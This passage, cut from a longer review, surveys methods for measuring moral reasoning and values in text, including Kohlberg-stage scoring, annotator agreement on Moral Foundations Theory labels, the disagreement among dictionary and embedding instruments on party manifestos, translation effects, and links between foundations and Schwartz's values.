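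Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies and found that moral reasoning and behaviour are related overall, which makes these distinctions more useful. He also found that the relationship depends on other things, perhaps including how much people care about being consistent. A stage label on a comment is therefore weak evidence about how its writer will behave.

Researchers can also classify reasons without ranking them. In *Automated Classification of Modes of Moral Reasoning in Judicial Decisions*, Ash, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on articles by consequentialist philosophers, who judge acts by their results, and deontologists, who judge them by duties and rules. It correctly classified more than 90% of new paragraphs by philosophers. They then applied it to opinions from American circuit courts and found that consequentialist reasoning had become more common over time. Judges write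 differently from philosophers, so the classifier may be less accurate on their opinions. Still, court opinions are a sensible place to look for moral reasoning, because judges have to justify their decisions at length.

### Why so few researchers have scored texts by stage

Even the one Kohlberg-based paper that Vida and colleagues found doesn't score anyone's stage. In *Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment*, Rzepka and Araki (2012) set out to build a program that could tell whether an act was good or bad. They used Kohlberg's theory to list 134 Japanese expressions in opposing categories, such as praise and reprimands, awards and penalties, or legal and illegal. The program searched blogs for an act, such as driving after drinking, and counted the expressions that appeared with it.

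Seven Japanese people had rated 72 acts from −5 (most unethical) to +5 (most ethical). The program's best accuracy was 70.3% with the Kohlberg-based list and 77% with a list of emotional expressions. Rzepka and Araki also included a Kohlberg-based word list in a system inspired by Jeremy Bentham's method of calculating pleasure and pain. In both cases, they used Kohlberg's theory to help choose vocabulary, not to classify people's reasons.

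Most texts are short, which is one obstacle to classifying the reasons in them. *Development of an ecological, immersive approach to socio-moral reasoning assessment* (Neveu, Salles and colleagues, 2026) describes how scorers assess teenagers' spoken answers on the So-Moral task, which has five levels adapted from theories like Kohlberg's. In one example, a teenager would share exam answers with a friend because everyone has their own difficulties and "the school system is trash". This answer scores 4.5 and would need to explain what is wrong with the system to reach 5, so one more sentence could have changed the score.

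When a response combines levels that aren't next to each other, scorers use the highest one. Another teenager refuses to share answers because the teacher is present, which is a Level 1 reason, but also argues that copying defeats the purpose of studying, which is a Level 5 reason. The response scores 5 rather than the average, 3.

People can learn to score such answers reliably. In *Sociomoral Reasoning Skills during Childhood*, two trained assistants scored children's answers on a version of this task with an intraclass correlation of 0.89. This measure gives less weight to small disagreements than to large ones, so it isn't directly comparable with the kappas for moral foundations. Even the short, 11-question test used in *Sociomoral Reasoning in Adults with ADHD* needed someone to score the reason for each answer using a manual.

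No large public collection of texts labelled with Kohlberg's stages seems to exist, so training a classifier is harder than it is with MFT. The closest attempt is *Infusing Expert Knowledge Into a Deep Neural Network Using Attention Mechanism* (Tato and Nkambou, 2022), which aimed to let a video game score players' moral reasoning as they explained their decisions. Tato and Nkambou had 731 answers in French to So-Moral dilemmas, of which 53 did not fit any level. Only 52 of the remaining 678 were at Level 5 after they combined the in-between scores with the level above.

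An earlier version of their classifier had an accuracy of 92%, but it predicted only Levels 1 and 3. Those two levels make up 69% of the 678 answers, so a classifier that predicts only these could get at most 69% right. For the new version, Tato and Nkambou also compared each answer with the experts' written descriptions of the levels. These comparisons alone gave an accuracy of 40%, and a neural network alone reached 53%. Combining the two raised accuracy to 65%, and letting several specialised networks vote raised it to 75%.

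This is real progress, especially since the final version had an average F1 of 0.73 and so did not depend entirely on the common levels. But testing on a fifth of the 678 answers means using about 136, of which only about ten would be at Level 5. Ten answers are too few to show whether the classifier reliably recognises the most advanced reasoning.

Research on another stage theory suggests that more data would help. Ego development theory describes how adults make sense of themselves and the world, and psychologists measure it by asking people to complete sentences, typically 36. In *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions*, Madl and Cook-Greuter (2026) developed a scoring tool using 43,933 scored sentences, and calibrated and evaluated it using 851 complete tests. The tool chose exactly the same stage as the expert in 86.1% of cases. Cook-Greuter had scored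 all 851 tests herself, but agreement was almost the same (85.1%) on 47 tests scored by someone else.

Two leading language models given the full scoring manual agreed with the expert only 40% to 45% of the time. To protect participants' privacy, Madl and Cook-Greuter tested those models on examples derived from the manual, so the comparison with their own tool isn't exact, but the gap is large. Unlike labelling moral foundations, stage scoring may need much more than a good prompt.

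Much recent work on stage scoring studies text written by language models. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, used language models to assign stages to other models' answers, while Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, asked nine human experts to sort models' answers into Kohlberg's three levels. Neither set of labels can be used to test whether a classifier works on ordinary people's writing. *Human-in-the-loop semantic learning analytics for assessing moral-value reasoning* classifies students' answers to questions about AI ethics, but by the issue they raise, such as biased data, and the solution they propose, such as employee training, rather than by stage.

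### Women, care and justice

Kohlberg built his theory on interviews with boys. In 1982 the psychologist Carol Gilligan argued that it undervalued a way of reasoning more common among women, which focuses on relationships and caring for people instead of rights and rules. Her best-known example is Amy, an 11-year-old who thought that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug but should talk to the druggist and find another way to get the money. She worried about what would happen to Heinz's wife if he went to prison. Amy scored lower than a boy of the same age who reasoned that a life is worth more than money.

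Any difference between the sexes in moral reasoning appears to be small. Lawrence Walker's 1984 review of studies using Kohlberg's stages found that most reported no significant difference. In 2000 Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined the available studies and found that women used care reasoning slightly more than men, by 0.28 standard deviations, while men used justice reasoning slightly more, by 0.19. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.28 means the average woman uses care reasoning more than about 61% of men do.

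Gilligan also argued that Kohlberg's scale undervalues care. If she is right, it underrates anyone who reasons like Amy, whether or not women do so more than men. A classifier trained on his stages might give a low score to a nurse who explains why she couldn't leave a frightened patient alone, and a high score to a colleague who talks about patients' rights. Kohlberg later accepted that his theory covered only part of morality.

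### The higher stages in other cultures

Researchers have used Kohlberg's interview in countries including Mexico, Taiwan, Turkey, Kenya and India. Most compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time, but the results generally support the order of the stages. The highest stage people reach varies more. Most middle-class adults in American cities reach Stage 4, and a few use some Stage 5 reasoning. In isolated villages, researchers rarely find an adult beyond Stage 3.

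Kohlberg argued that people develop new ways of reasoning only when they need them. Care and trust work well in a village where everyone knows everyone else, but people who move to a city have to deal with strangers and start to see the need for formal laws. This is plausible, but the top of the scale also reflects the ideas of particular philosophers, especially Immanuel Kant and John Rawls. A village elder with a sophisticated view of what people owe their community might get a low score because the scoring manual doesn't describe that kind of reasoning well.

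Rest and colleagues treat similarity between cultures as something to test, rather than assuming that the stages are universal. Text researchers should test this too before comparing countries. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a low average score for a country's newspapers means that the writers reason less abstractly or that the scoring manual fits them badly.

### Reasons that come after the judgment

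Haidt's claim that people usually judge first and find reasons afterwards is a more direct challenge. If he is right, the reasons Kohlberg's interviewers collected were mostly not what led people to their answers. A high stage might then show that someone is good at defending a judgment, but reveal little about how they reached it.

Rest and colleagues accept part of this. They cite research showing that people can report their conclusions but not the mental processes behind them, and they use it as one argument for replacing the interview with a recognition test. Nucci (2016), in *Recovering the role of reasoning in moral education*, defends a central role for reasoning and argues that moral thinking keeps developing after adolescence, partly through public discussion of a society's practices.

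There is some evidence that discussion changes how people reason. Moshe Blatt, a student of Kohlberg's, led weekly debates about moral dilemmas with a class of children, and after 12 weeks over half of them had moved up a full stage. Later studies usually found gains of a third of a stage or less. These results are compatible with Haidt's view, since the children could have learned to give better reasons for judgments they still made intuitively.

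The objection is only a limited problem for text research. If a writer argues that society would collapse without laws, "Stage 4" correctly describes her argument even if she thought of it after making up her mind, but the label doesn't show that the argument caused her opinion. Researchers using MFT face the same problem, because a writer can also mention fairness to justify a judgment that began as disgust. The So-Moral task handles this sensibly by scoring the decision and the reason separately.

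### From stages to schemas

Rest and colleagues responded to the criticisms by replacing the six stages with three "schemas", or general ways of thinking about how people should cooperate:

| Schema | Kohlberg's stages | What makes an act right |
|---|---|---|
| Personal interest | 2 and 3 | It benefits the person or those close to them |
| Maintaining norms | 4 | It follows the rules and roles that keep society in order |
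| Postconventional | 5 and 6 | It serves ideals that people can share and are free to question |

People use all of the schemas to some extent, and as they develop they use the more complex ones more often, rather than moving from one to the next. This fits Kohlberg's finding that people reason at their main stage only about two-thirds of the time. This view also suits long texts, where a writer may appeal to self-interest in one paragraph and to rights in the next. A researcher could report the share of reasons in each schema instead of choosing one label for the whole text.

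The postconventional schema is also broader than Kohlberg's Stage 6, which relies on a particular view of justice. Rest and colleagues describe the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's experience on an American commission that wrote rules for research on human subjects. Its 11 members could agree on specific cases but not on the principles that justified their decisions. Rest and colleagues conclude that good moral reasoning doesn't have to start from a single principle. A utilitarian and a defender of individual rights can both count as postconventional if they appeal to ideals that others could share and that they are willing to defend. Someone who treats a religious command as beyond question doesn't count as postconventional.

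Three labels should be easier for annotators to learn than six. But the personal interest label combines Stages 2 and 3, so it covers both a man who wants his wife alive to look after the children and a man who can't bear to lose her. Rest and colleagues combined the stages because people's answers to the Defining Issues Test did not separate them. The test is unsuitable for young children, among whom the difference may be clearer. The difference is also often clear in written arguments, so a text researcher might do better to keep the two stages separate.

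## How far coders and tools agree when the theory is the same

A researcher needs to know how much results vary when everyone uses the same theory before attributing an odd result to the theory itself. If two tools based on Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) rank the same speeches in unrelated orders, a third order from a tool based on Schwartz's values is little evidence of a difference between the theories.

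### Agreement on whether a text is moral

Reinig and colleagues collected agreement scores from 14 projects in which people labelled texts for morality, mostly with some version of MFT. Nine of them show the range:

| Material | Labels | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | Moral or not | Krippendorff's alpha | −0.03 |
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | 10 | Fleiss's kappa | 0.16 to 0.46 |
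| Arguments | 5 | Cohen's kappa | 0.28 to 0.53 |
| Facebook posts on vaccination | 12, including liberty | Cohen's kappa | 0.32 |
| Tweets on COVID-19 vaccines | 12, including liberty | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.61 |
| Facebook advertisements on COVID-19 vaccines | 6, including liberty | Cohen's kappa | 0.74 |
| Tweets by American politicians | 10 | Cohen's kappa | 0.79 |
| Summarised reasons for vaccine hesitancy | 10 | Cohen's kappa | 0.85 |
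| Words from a Chinese moral dictionary | Foundations plus new ones | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.91 |

As Reinig and colleagues caution, these scores are not comparable, so the table can't show, for instance, that the people who labelled advertisements were more careful than those who labelled tweets. It does show that agreement on texts "annotated with MFT" can range from chance level to near-unanimity.

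The news project at the top of the table is the most informative. Its annotators first decided whether a sentence contained moral language, and they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. But on the sentences they all considered moral, their agreement about the type of concern, such as loyalty or purity, was 0.85.

The 0.85 somewhat overstates agreement, since the sentences that everyone recognises as moral are probably the clearest ones. Still, the other projects fit the same pattern. Reinig and colleagues point out that all the high scores come from material already filtered for moral content, such as politicians' tweets about abortion and guns, or words from a moral dictionary. They conclude that the hard part is deciding what counts as moral language.

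Unfiltered text contains very little moral content. PsyPost's *Everyday talk contains less moral content than assumed, study finds* reports research in which people guessed that about a fifth of their conversation was moral. The figure was 3.9% in recordings of everyday talk and 2.2% in Facebook posts.

Kappa is lower when moral posts are rare, even if annotators are just as accurate. Two annotators who each recognise 90% of moral posts, wrongly mark 2% of the others and make their mistakes independently would have a kappa of about 0.44 if 22 posts in 1,000 were moral. If half were moral, their kappa would be about 0.78.

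So part of the gap between the low and high scores in the table may come from the choice of texts. That choice can't explain the news project's score, though, because annotators as competent as the two imaginary ones would have scored well above zero. The people who labelled the news must have had quite different ideas of what "moral" meant.

### One comment and five labels

One Reddit commenter says they consider Bernie Sanders racist and so will obviously think the same of supporters of Marine Le Pen, the French far-right politician. Three trained annotators labelled this comment for the Reddit collection. One chose equality, another chose care, purity and equality, and the third chose loyalty and authority. Together they used five of the six available foundations, and only equality was chosen by more than one annotator.

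Trager and colleagues' rule for combining votes labels the comment as equality, but Mformer's looser rule gives it all five labels, so it becomes a training example for each.

Reinig and colleagues suspect that the three annotators disagreed because people label by association when they lack specific instructions, not because their moral outlooks differed. The word "racist" makes them think of equality, and "supporters" makes them think of loyalty, whatever the commenter meant.

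The writer of another comment doesn't know about Le Pen but finds Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right politician, worryingly close to fascism. Two annotators chose equality, one of them adding care and purity, while the third chose authority. The commenter presumably wants to defend equality, and Wilders presumably values authority. Both answers are reasonable if the instructions don't specify whose concerns to label.

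### Whose care, and for whom

Roy, Pacheco and Goldwasser (2021), in *Identifying Morality Frames in Political Tweets using Relational Learning*, label roles as well as foundations. In a tweet about care, the roles can include someone who needs care, someone who provides it, and someone or something that causes harm. They call the combination of a foundation and its roles a morality frame.

They compare two tweets about the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law known as Obamacare. In one, a conservative politician promises to protect small businesses in Mississippi from the law's costs, and in the other, a liberal calls the law a life saver for people with existing medical conditions. Both tweets are about care, but the first presents the law as the source of harm and the second presents it as the source of care.

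The researchers had people mark the roles in 1,599 tweets by American politicians, then calculated how strongly each label and role leaned towards one party. In the table, positive scores lean left and negative scores lean right. Scores beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual if the parties did not differ.

| Topic | Foundation | Role that leans furthest right | Role that leans furthest left |
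|---|---|---|---|
| Health care law | Care (+2.2) | The law causes harm (−5.7) | The law provides care (+5.6) |
| Guns | Care (+0.6) | Law-abiding citizens need care (−4.8) | Guns cause harm (+4.1) |
| Abortion | Care (+1.4) | Planned Parenthood causes harm (−3.2) | Planned Parenthood provides care (+0.5) |
| Immigration | Authority (−6.8) | Obama fails as an authority (−0.5) | The Supreme Court fails as an authority (+5.3) |

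On guns, the care label barely separates the parties, while the roles separate them sharply. On immigration, roles add less because the authority label is already strongly associated with the right. Roles add most when both sides appeal to the same concern.

Roy and colleagues then trained a model on these tweets and used it to label 9,676 others about abortion. The results are more complicated than Reinig and colleagues' summary that conservatives care about unborn life and liberals about women. Democrats appealed most to fairness and Republicans most to purity, with care second for both. Republicans usually treated life as something sacred that people might degrade, which falls under purity. Both parties expressed care for women but disagreed about who was helping them and who was hurting them. Democrats presented Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and other reproductive health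 care, as caring for women, while Republicans presented it as harming them.

People who checked 50 of these tweets found that the model's label for the foundation was right 88% of the time and its label for the role 75% of the time. The model is also built on the assumption that members of a party feel the same way about a given organisation, so it would tend to hide disagreements within a party. The contrast over Planned Parenthood is still believable because it also appears in the tweets that people labelled, though only weakly on the Democratic side.

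Another of the paper's findings is less reliable. In Republican tweets, the model labeled Donald Trump as someone who provides care before a crowd stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, and as someone who causes harm afterward. A care label without roles would not have shown this change. But when people checked the roles the model gave Trump, only half were correct.

In *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, Kraft and Klemmensen compared the sentences in which politicians use moral terms and found that liberals and conservatives use the same terms with different meanings. If they are right, a count of moral words can be the same for two parties that disagree about what those words mean.

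### Six instruments on the same manifestos

Annotators disagree partly because people read differently. Software applies its rules consistently, but tools for the same theory can still disagree with one another. Stecker and Hopp (2025), in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, compared such tools on 961,455 sentences from 810 election manifestos by 324 parties in 29 countries. Hopp had led the team that built one of the tools.

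They chose six instruments that researchers can use without labelling any data. Three are the original Moral Foundations Dictionary, its version 2.0 and the extended version (eMFD). Distributed Dictionary Representations (DDR) measures how close a text's word vectors are to those of a few typical words for each foundation. Contextualized Construct Representation (CCR) compares whole sentences with statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and with short descriptions of moral violations. The sixth is MoralBERT, the set of classifiers trained on social media.

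Stecker and Hopp first scored all the manifestos in English, using translations where necessary. They gave every sentence a score for the virtue and the vice of each foundation, then averaged the sentences in each manifesto. The instruments behaved very differently:

| Instrument | Standard deviation divided by mean | Correlations among its own foundation scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 0.93 | Almost none |
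| Version 2.0 | 0.89 | Almost none |
| eMFD | 0.19 | Mostly 0.3 to 0.5 |
| DDR | 0.07 | Mostly 0.6 to 0.9 |
| CCR | 0.57 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| MoralBERT | 1.19 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

DDR gave nearly all the manifestos similar scores, and a manifesto that scored high for care usually scored high for purity and authority too. The scores are therefore not much use for identifying which foundation a party appeals to. DDR may have picked up something more general, such as how abstract the language was.

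To compare instruments with one another, Stecker and Hopp used Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two instruments rank the same texts. Leaving aside ties, the formula is

tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of texts that both instruments put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. Five manifestos make ten pairs. If two instruments agree on the order of eight pairs and disagree on two, tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. If they agree on only half the pairs, tau is 0, and knowing one ranking is no help in guessing the other.

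Most correlations between instruments were close to zero when averaged over the foundations. The clearest exception was between the original dictionary and version 2.0, which is unsurprising because the second extends the first. CCR correlated slightly with MoralBERT and the eMFD. The eMFD did not correlate with the other two dictionaries, even though all three work by looking up words.

The six instruments might agree better on the texts they were designed for. Most were developed on other kinds of text, such as sermons, news or social media, and the word vectors for DDR came from Wikipedia. But political scientists do use these instruments on political texts, and a reader who sees "we measured moral foundations" would not guess that the choice among them mattered this much. Stecker and Hopp also left out prompted language models because of their cost, undisclosed training and variable answers,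 so the study can't show whether such models would agree with one another.

### The same question with six answers

Low correlations would matter less if all the instruments led to the same conclusions about parties. Stecker and Hopp checked this by repeating a 2022 study by Linda Bos and Sophie Minihold of whether a party's ideology predicts the moral language in its manifesto. Experts had rated the parties on a scale from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Ratings were available for 92 of the manifestos. The analysis controlled for year, country and whether the party was in government.

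With the eMFD and DDR, ideology mostly made no difference. With the original dictionary, it predicted the use of three of the five virtues, and with CCR it predicted two virtues and one vice. With MoralBERT, ideology was related to the use of a few foundations.

Fairness is the most troubling case. Traditionalist parties appeal to fairness less than green and libertarian parties do when measured with the dictionaries, but more when measured with CCR. Two researchers could apply these instruments to the same 92 manifestos, publish opposite findings, and both cite MFT as their basis. The original dictionary's results for fairness and loyalty are also hard to interpret on their own, because the virtue and the vice moved in the same direction.

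One weakness of the replication is that it differs from the original study, which covered only Dutch and German manifestos, analysed single sentences and took account of whether a sentence was positive or negative. Another is that it produces up to 60 results (five foundations, a virtue and a vice for each, and six instruments), about three of which would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. Chance could explain a few isolated findings, but it is a poor explanation for significant effects that point in opposite directions.

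Results also varied by language. When Stecker and Hopp used the manifestos in their original languages, the word lists linked traditionalist parties to more care language in Dutch- and German-speaking countries and to less in English-speaking ones. CCR showed a positive link in Dutch-speaking countries and a negative tendency in Spanish-speaking ones. These differences could come from the instruments or from the countries' politics, and the study cannot separate the two.

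Disagreement among coders and tools makes it hard to compare frameworks. Suppose a researcher scores party manifestos with an MFT dictionary and a classifier for Schwartz's values, and gets different results for the parties. The theories might be responsible, but a dictionary and a classifier for the same theory would probably have differed too. A fair test would use the same two or more kinds of tool for both theories, so that the researcher could see whether changing the theory affects the results more than changing the tool.

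### Dictionaries and trained coders

When instruments disagree, at least one must be wrong, and researchers need human coding to compare them against to find out which. Stecker and Hopp could do this in part, because coders for the Manifesto Project, which collects the manifestos, had already marked passages about traditional morality. CCR came closest to those codes by a wide margin. This counts in its favour, but traditional morality is a much narrower category than the five foundations.

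*Moral reckoning* (Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) compared coders and tools more directly. Trained coders annotated moral rhetoric in German party manifestos, and the researchers then scored the manifestos with several dictionary-based measures. None of the measures captured the trends that the coders had found.

People who use dictionaries usually admit that dictionaries misclassify individual sentences, but argue that the errors cancel out over a long text. That is true only if the errors are random. A party that writes at length about child care and nursing care, for example, could score high for the care foundation throughout its chapter on social policy, and more pages would not correct the mistake. The result from Rehbein and colleagues suggests that such errors are common enough in manifestos to distort overall trends.

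On the tweets that Roy and colleagues studied, the original dictionary had an average F1 of 0.30 for choosing a tweet's main foundation, while their best model reached 0.72 against the same human labels. The comparison favours the model, which had trained on similar tweets and was also given each author's party and each tweet's topic. Even so, the gap of 0.42 between two tools for the same theory is larger than many of the differences that researchers might attribute to a change of theory.

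### Moral words and the writer's own concerns

Even if a tool detected every appeal to purity correctly, this would not by itself show that people who write about purity care about it more than others do. Journalists quote people they disagree with, politicians adapt to their audience, and a headteacher may constantly complain about disobedient children because discipline is part of her job.

In *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, Brendan Kennedy and colleagues (2021) compared people's Facebook updates with their questionnaire answers. They found that people's moral concerns can be identified from their language, but that the strength of the link varies by foundation. This result is more encouraging than that of Boyd and colleagues, who compared people's essays with their scores on Schwartz's values.

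Using a list of moral words, Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language*, found an uneven link between people's language and the moral concerns they reported. People who used more virtue words tended to report more concern with care and purity, while those who used more vice words tended to report less concern with authority. The paper's summary mentions no such link for fairness or loyalty.

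The result for vice words casts doubt on the assumption that using a moral word shows support for its foundation. Words such as "cruel" and "betray" condemn violations, but the people who use them on Facebook do not seem to be strict moralists. Perhaps they are more often criticising the people in charge, or care less about sounding respectful.

There is also very little moral language to analyze. Participants wrote about 40 updates each on average, so if only 2.2% of these were moral, as in the research on everyday talk, the average participant wrote fewer than one moral post. A tool that does predict people's concerns from these updates must be drawing much of its information from other topics, such as church, family or politics. A tool could therefore predict a writer's concerns well but detect moral language poorly, or the reverse. Researchers need to decide which they want before they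 choose a tool.

### Translating texts and translating word lists

Most labelled collections and dictionaries are in English, so researchers working in other languages have to translate either the texts or the tools. The evidence for translating the texts is better.

Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, used a language model to translate 51,744 posts from the Twitter and Reddit collections into Polish for about $200. Skórski then trained one classifier on the English posts and another on the Polish ones, with the same human labels, to see whether the Polish classifier did worse. The scores are AUROC values, the probability that a classifier rates a random post with the label above a random post without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

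| Foundation | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Purity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

The losses were tiny overall but larger in some subsets, reaching 0.047 for authority in tweets about All Lives Matter. The translations were also imperfect, and one post about sleeping with someone became noticeably cruder in Polish. Still, most of what the classifiers used to recognise the foundations survived translation.

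The study offers limited evidence about Polish morality, because the labels came from people who had read the posts in English, and no Polish speaker labelled the translations. A Polish reader might see loyalty where an American saw authority, and this design could not show that. Skórski attributes the larger loss for authority to real differences in how Polish people talk about it. But the Polish posts are translations of posts written in English, so some loss of meaning in translation seems a likelier cause.

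Translated dictionaries do much worse. Stecker and Hopp scored each manifesto twice, in its original language with a translated instrument and in English with the English one. If translation made no difference, both sets of scores would rank the manifestos the same way. For the original dictionary, the correlations ranged from 0 to a little above 0.5, and the German version did especially poorly on authority and purity. For CCR, most correlations were around 0.6. The results for DDR are less clear, because most of its correlations were above 0.6, yet Stecker and Hopp describe it in their discussion as the least consistent of the three.

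They suggest three possible reasons why the dictionary performed poorly. The translated lists may detect moral language specific to Dutch, German or Spanish, the English translations of the manifestos may be poor, or the lists themselves may be badly translated. Skórski's results make the second reason less likely, although they concern another language and another kind of text. The third is plausible because someone translating a list has to pick an equivalent for "fair" or "order" without knowing which sense the word will have in a text. Someone translating a sentence into Polish can use the context to choose the right words, and a classifier can learn from whatever words the translator chose.

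For a team using MFT outside English, translating the texts into English or the training data into the local language therefore looks safer than translating a word list. Neither method would detect a moral concern that the English labels leave out.

### What better guidelines and frames could repair

Much of the disagreement among annotators may be avoidable. Of the 54 papers with new resources that Reinig and colleagues examined, only 22 made their annotation guidelines public, and about half of those guidelines were no longer than a page. Few people could apply a theory consistently after reading one page about it. Reinig and colleagues recommend writing more detailed guidelines and having annotators label frames to show whose concern a label describes.

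The first recommendation has some support. In the Portuguese part of *MFTCXplain*, two annotators labelled 1,067 tweets with ten moral categories and a non-moral one, and marked the words that justified each choice. Their kappas were above 0.6 for all eleven categories and above 0.8 for four of them, but only after they had met to discuss their disagreements and clear up misunderstandings. The discussion raised their scores, so the final figures don't measure how well two people would agree if they had only the instructions. The Italian, Persian and English parts had one annotator each, so agreement can't be measured for them.

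*Extracting latent moral information from text narratives* reports six studies in which traditional methods of coding moral content gave rather low reliability, and more detailed training made little difference. Features of the texts and characteristics of the coders predicted reliability better than training did. If that holds generally, longer guidelines will help with misunderstandings, such as whether to label Wilders's values or his critic's, but some disagreement will remain because people see different things in the same text.

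Agreement on frames has been higher so far, but under easier conditions. When Roy and colleagues had crowd workers mark the roles in tweets, average agreement in the final round was between 0.60 and 0.77, depending on the foundation. The measure was strict. If one worker marked "President Trump" and another only "Trump", the word "President" counted as a disagreement. But the researchers had kept only the workers who did well in a trial round and told them in advance which foundation each tweet expressed. The workers never had to decide whether a tweet was moral, which is where the annotators of the news sentences had failed.

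Identifying roles is also much easier for a model when the foundation is supplied. With the correct foundation, the model's average F1 for roles rose from 0.59 to 0.79, because it had to choose among three or four roles instead of sixteen. *Towards Few-Shot Identification of Morality Frames using In-Context Learning* (Roy, Nakshatri and Goldwasser, 2023) reported a similar result for GPT-J, a small language model. With five examples per category, GPT-J's F1 for the foundation was 0.44. When the researchers supplied the foundation, its F1 for roles was 0.68 in tweets about care and 0.75 in tweets about fairness, but only 0.36 in tweets about authority.

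Frames take more work to label than single foundations, but newer models could reduce that work. In *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025), GPT-5 did clearly better than two Llama models on the same political tweets. *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025) used GPT-4o to suggest a foundation and its roles for tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, with an explanation that an annotator can check. Annotators who see the same suggestion may agree with the model, and so with one another, without reading the tweet any more carefully. Projects that use such help should have some annotators work without it, on unfiltered texts, and report their agreement separately.

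## Whether labels from one framework can be translated into another

A rule for converting labels from Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) into Schwartz's values, such as replacing "authority" with "conformity", works only if texts that share a label under one theory mostly share a label under the other. A working rule would let a team that has labelled thousands of tweets with moral foundations study the writers' values without labelling the tweets again. It would also let researchers compare a study based on MFT with one based on Schwartz's values.

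### One tweet under three theories

The Twitter collection gives the label "authority" to the tweet that blames parents instead of the police and tells parents to teach their kids to obey the law. The Schwartz and Kohlberg labels that follow are only illustrations.

An annotator using MFT asks which concern the writer appeals to. The writer wants children to obey the law and blames parents whose children don't, so the label is authority. If the scheme splits each foundation into a virtue and a vice, the annotator also has to decide whether the tweet is about the obedience the writer recommends or the disobedience the writer complains about, and either choice is reasonable.

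An annotator using Schwartz's values asks which goal the writer wants people to pursue. Conformity seems the best fit, since it covers holding back from actions that break social rules. Tradition fits less well because the writer doesn't appeal to custom or religion. Security is possible, since many people want others to obey the law to keep the streets safe, but the writer never mentions safety. Unlike "authority", "conformity" has a place on a circle of values that shows which goals it competes with. But the label doesn't show that the writer is blaming someone.

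If someone tweets that people should obey the law but gives no reason, an annotator using Kohlberg's stages has nothing to label. If the tweet had ended with "or they'll get shot", the reason would be Stage 1. Without a reason, an annotator required to choose a stage would have to guess.

A text about personal success poses the opposite problem. *Morality and politics* (Miles and Vaisey, 2015) reproduces a statement from Schwartz's questionnaire that begins, "Being very successful is important to me." Schwartz uses it to measure achievement, so its value is clear. But the speaker doesn't judge anyone's conduct, so the statement has no MFT label and contains no moral judgment that one of Kohlberg's stages could describe.

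| Theory | Tweet about parenting | Statement about success |
|---|---|---|
| MFT | Authority (the collection's label) | No foundation (illustration) |
| Schwartz's values | Conformity (illustration) | Achievement (Schwartz's own classification) |
| Kohlberg's stages | No stage, because the writer gives no reason (illustration) | No stage, because there is no moral judgment to justify (illustration) |

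The main point of the tweet is probably to shift blame from police officers to parents. None of the three theories captures this, so an annotator would need to label roles to record it.

Replacing "authority" with "conformity" happens to work for this tweet. It would fail for a post that tells people to honour their ancestors (tradition) and for one that asks them to back the police so that their neighbourhood is safe (security), though an MFT annotator could label both "authority". Replacing "conformity" with "authority" can fail too. Someone who turns down her music because the neighbours are asleep is conforming in Schwartz's sense but isn't deferring to any authority.

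Foundations and stages are even harder to convert into each other. One person says the tax system would collapse if everyone cheated, and another says the army would collapse if everyone deserted. Both give Stage 4 reasons, but the first is about fairness and the second about loyalty.

### What people's answers show about the overlap

Psychologists have compared MFT with Schwartz's values by giving people both questionnaires. Gilad Feldman, in *Social Psychological and Personality Science*, combined five large cross-cultural samples totalling 32,492 people. People who put self-transcendence above self-enhancement tended to score higher on the individualizing foundations, care and fairness. Those who put conservation above openness to change tended to score higher on the binding foundations, loyalty, authority and purity. The links between foundations and values rose and fell in a wave around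 Schwartz's circle of values, as his theory predicts. Feldman still concluded that the two theories measure different things, because each helped predict moral attitudes and behaviour beyond what the other could.

Miles and Vaisey's results show which foundations belong with which values. They used a 2012 survey of 1,508 Americans and ran a factor analysis on 19 measures: the five foundations, the ten values and four measures from two other theories. They found three factors, which they called order, other-focus and self-focus. The numbers are loadings, which show how strongly each measure is related to a factor. The table includes only foundations and values with loadings above 0.30:

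| Factor | Foundations | Schwartz's values |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Authority 0.56, purity 0.56, loyalty 0.41 | Conformity 0.69, tradition 0.64, security 0.51 |
| Other-focus | Fairness 0.76, care 0.64 | Universalism 0.63, benevolence 0.36 |
| Self-focus | None | Power 0.78, achievement 0.76, hedonism 0.68, stimulation 0.63, self-direction 0.48 |

Half of Schwartz's values have no counterpart among the five foundations. Fairness and universalism match most closely, because Schwartz's questionnaire measures universalism partly with the statement that every person in the world should be treated equally, which an MFT annotator would label fairness. Authority is close to three of Schwartz's values but has no single equivalent. Care is closer to universalism than to benevolence, although looking after people sounds more like benevolence.

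Loyalty is the foundation most likely to mislead someone who translates labels by matching their names. In Schwartz's questionnaire, being loyal to one's friends counts as benevolence, alongside kindness. MFT's loyalty questions are about solidarity with families, teams and countries, including one about whether people should stand by relatives who have done something wrong.

These loadings are less certain than they look because the survey didn't include the MFT questions that Miles and Vaisey wanted to use. They estimated people's answers from a second national survey that did. They also print a table of correlations between individual foundations and values, but its rows for the values appear to be mislabelled. As printed, fairness correlates more strongly with conformity than with universalism, which contradicts the factor analysis.

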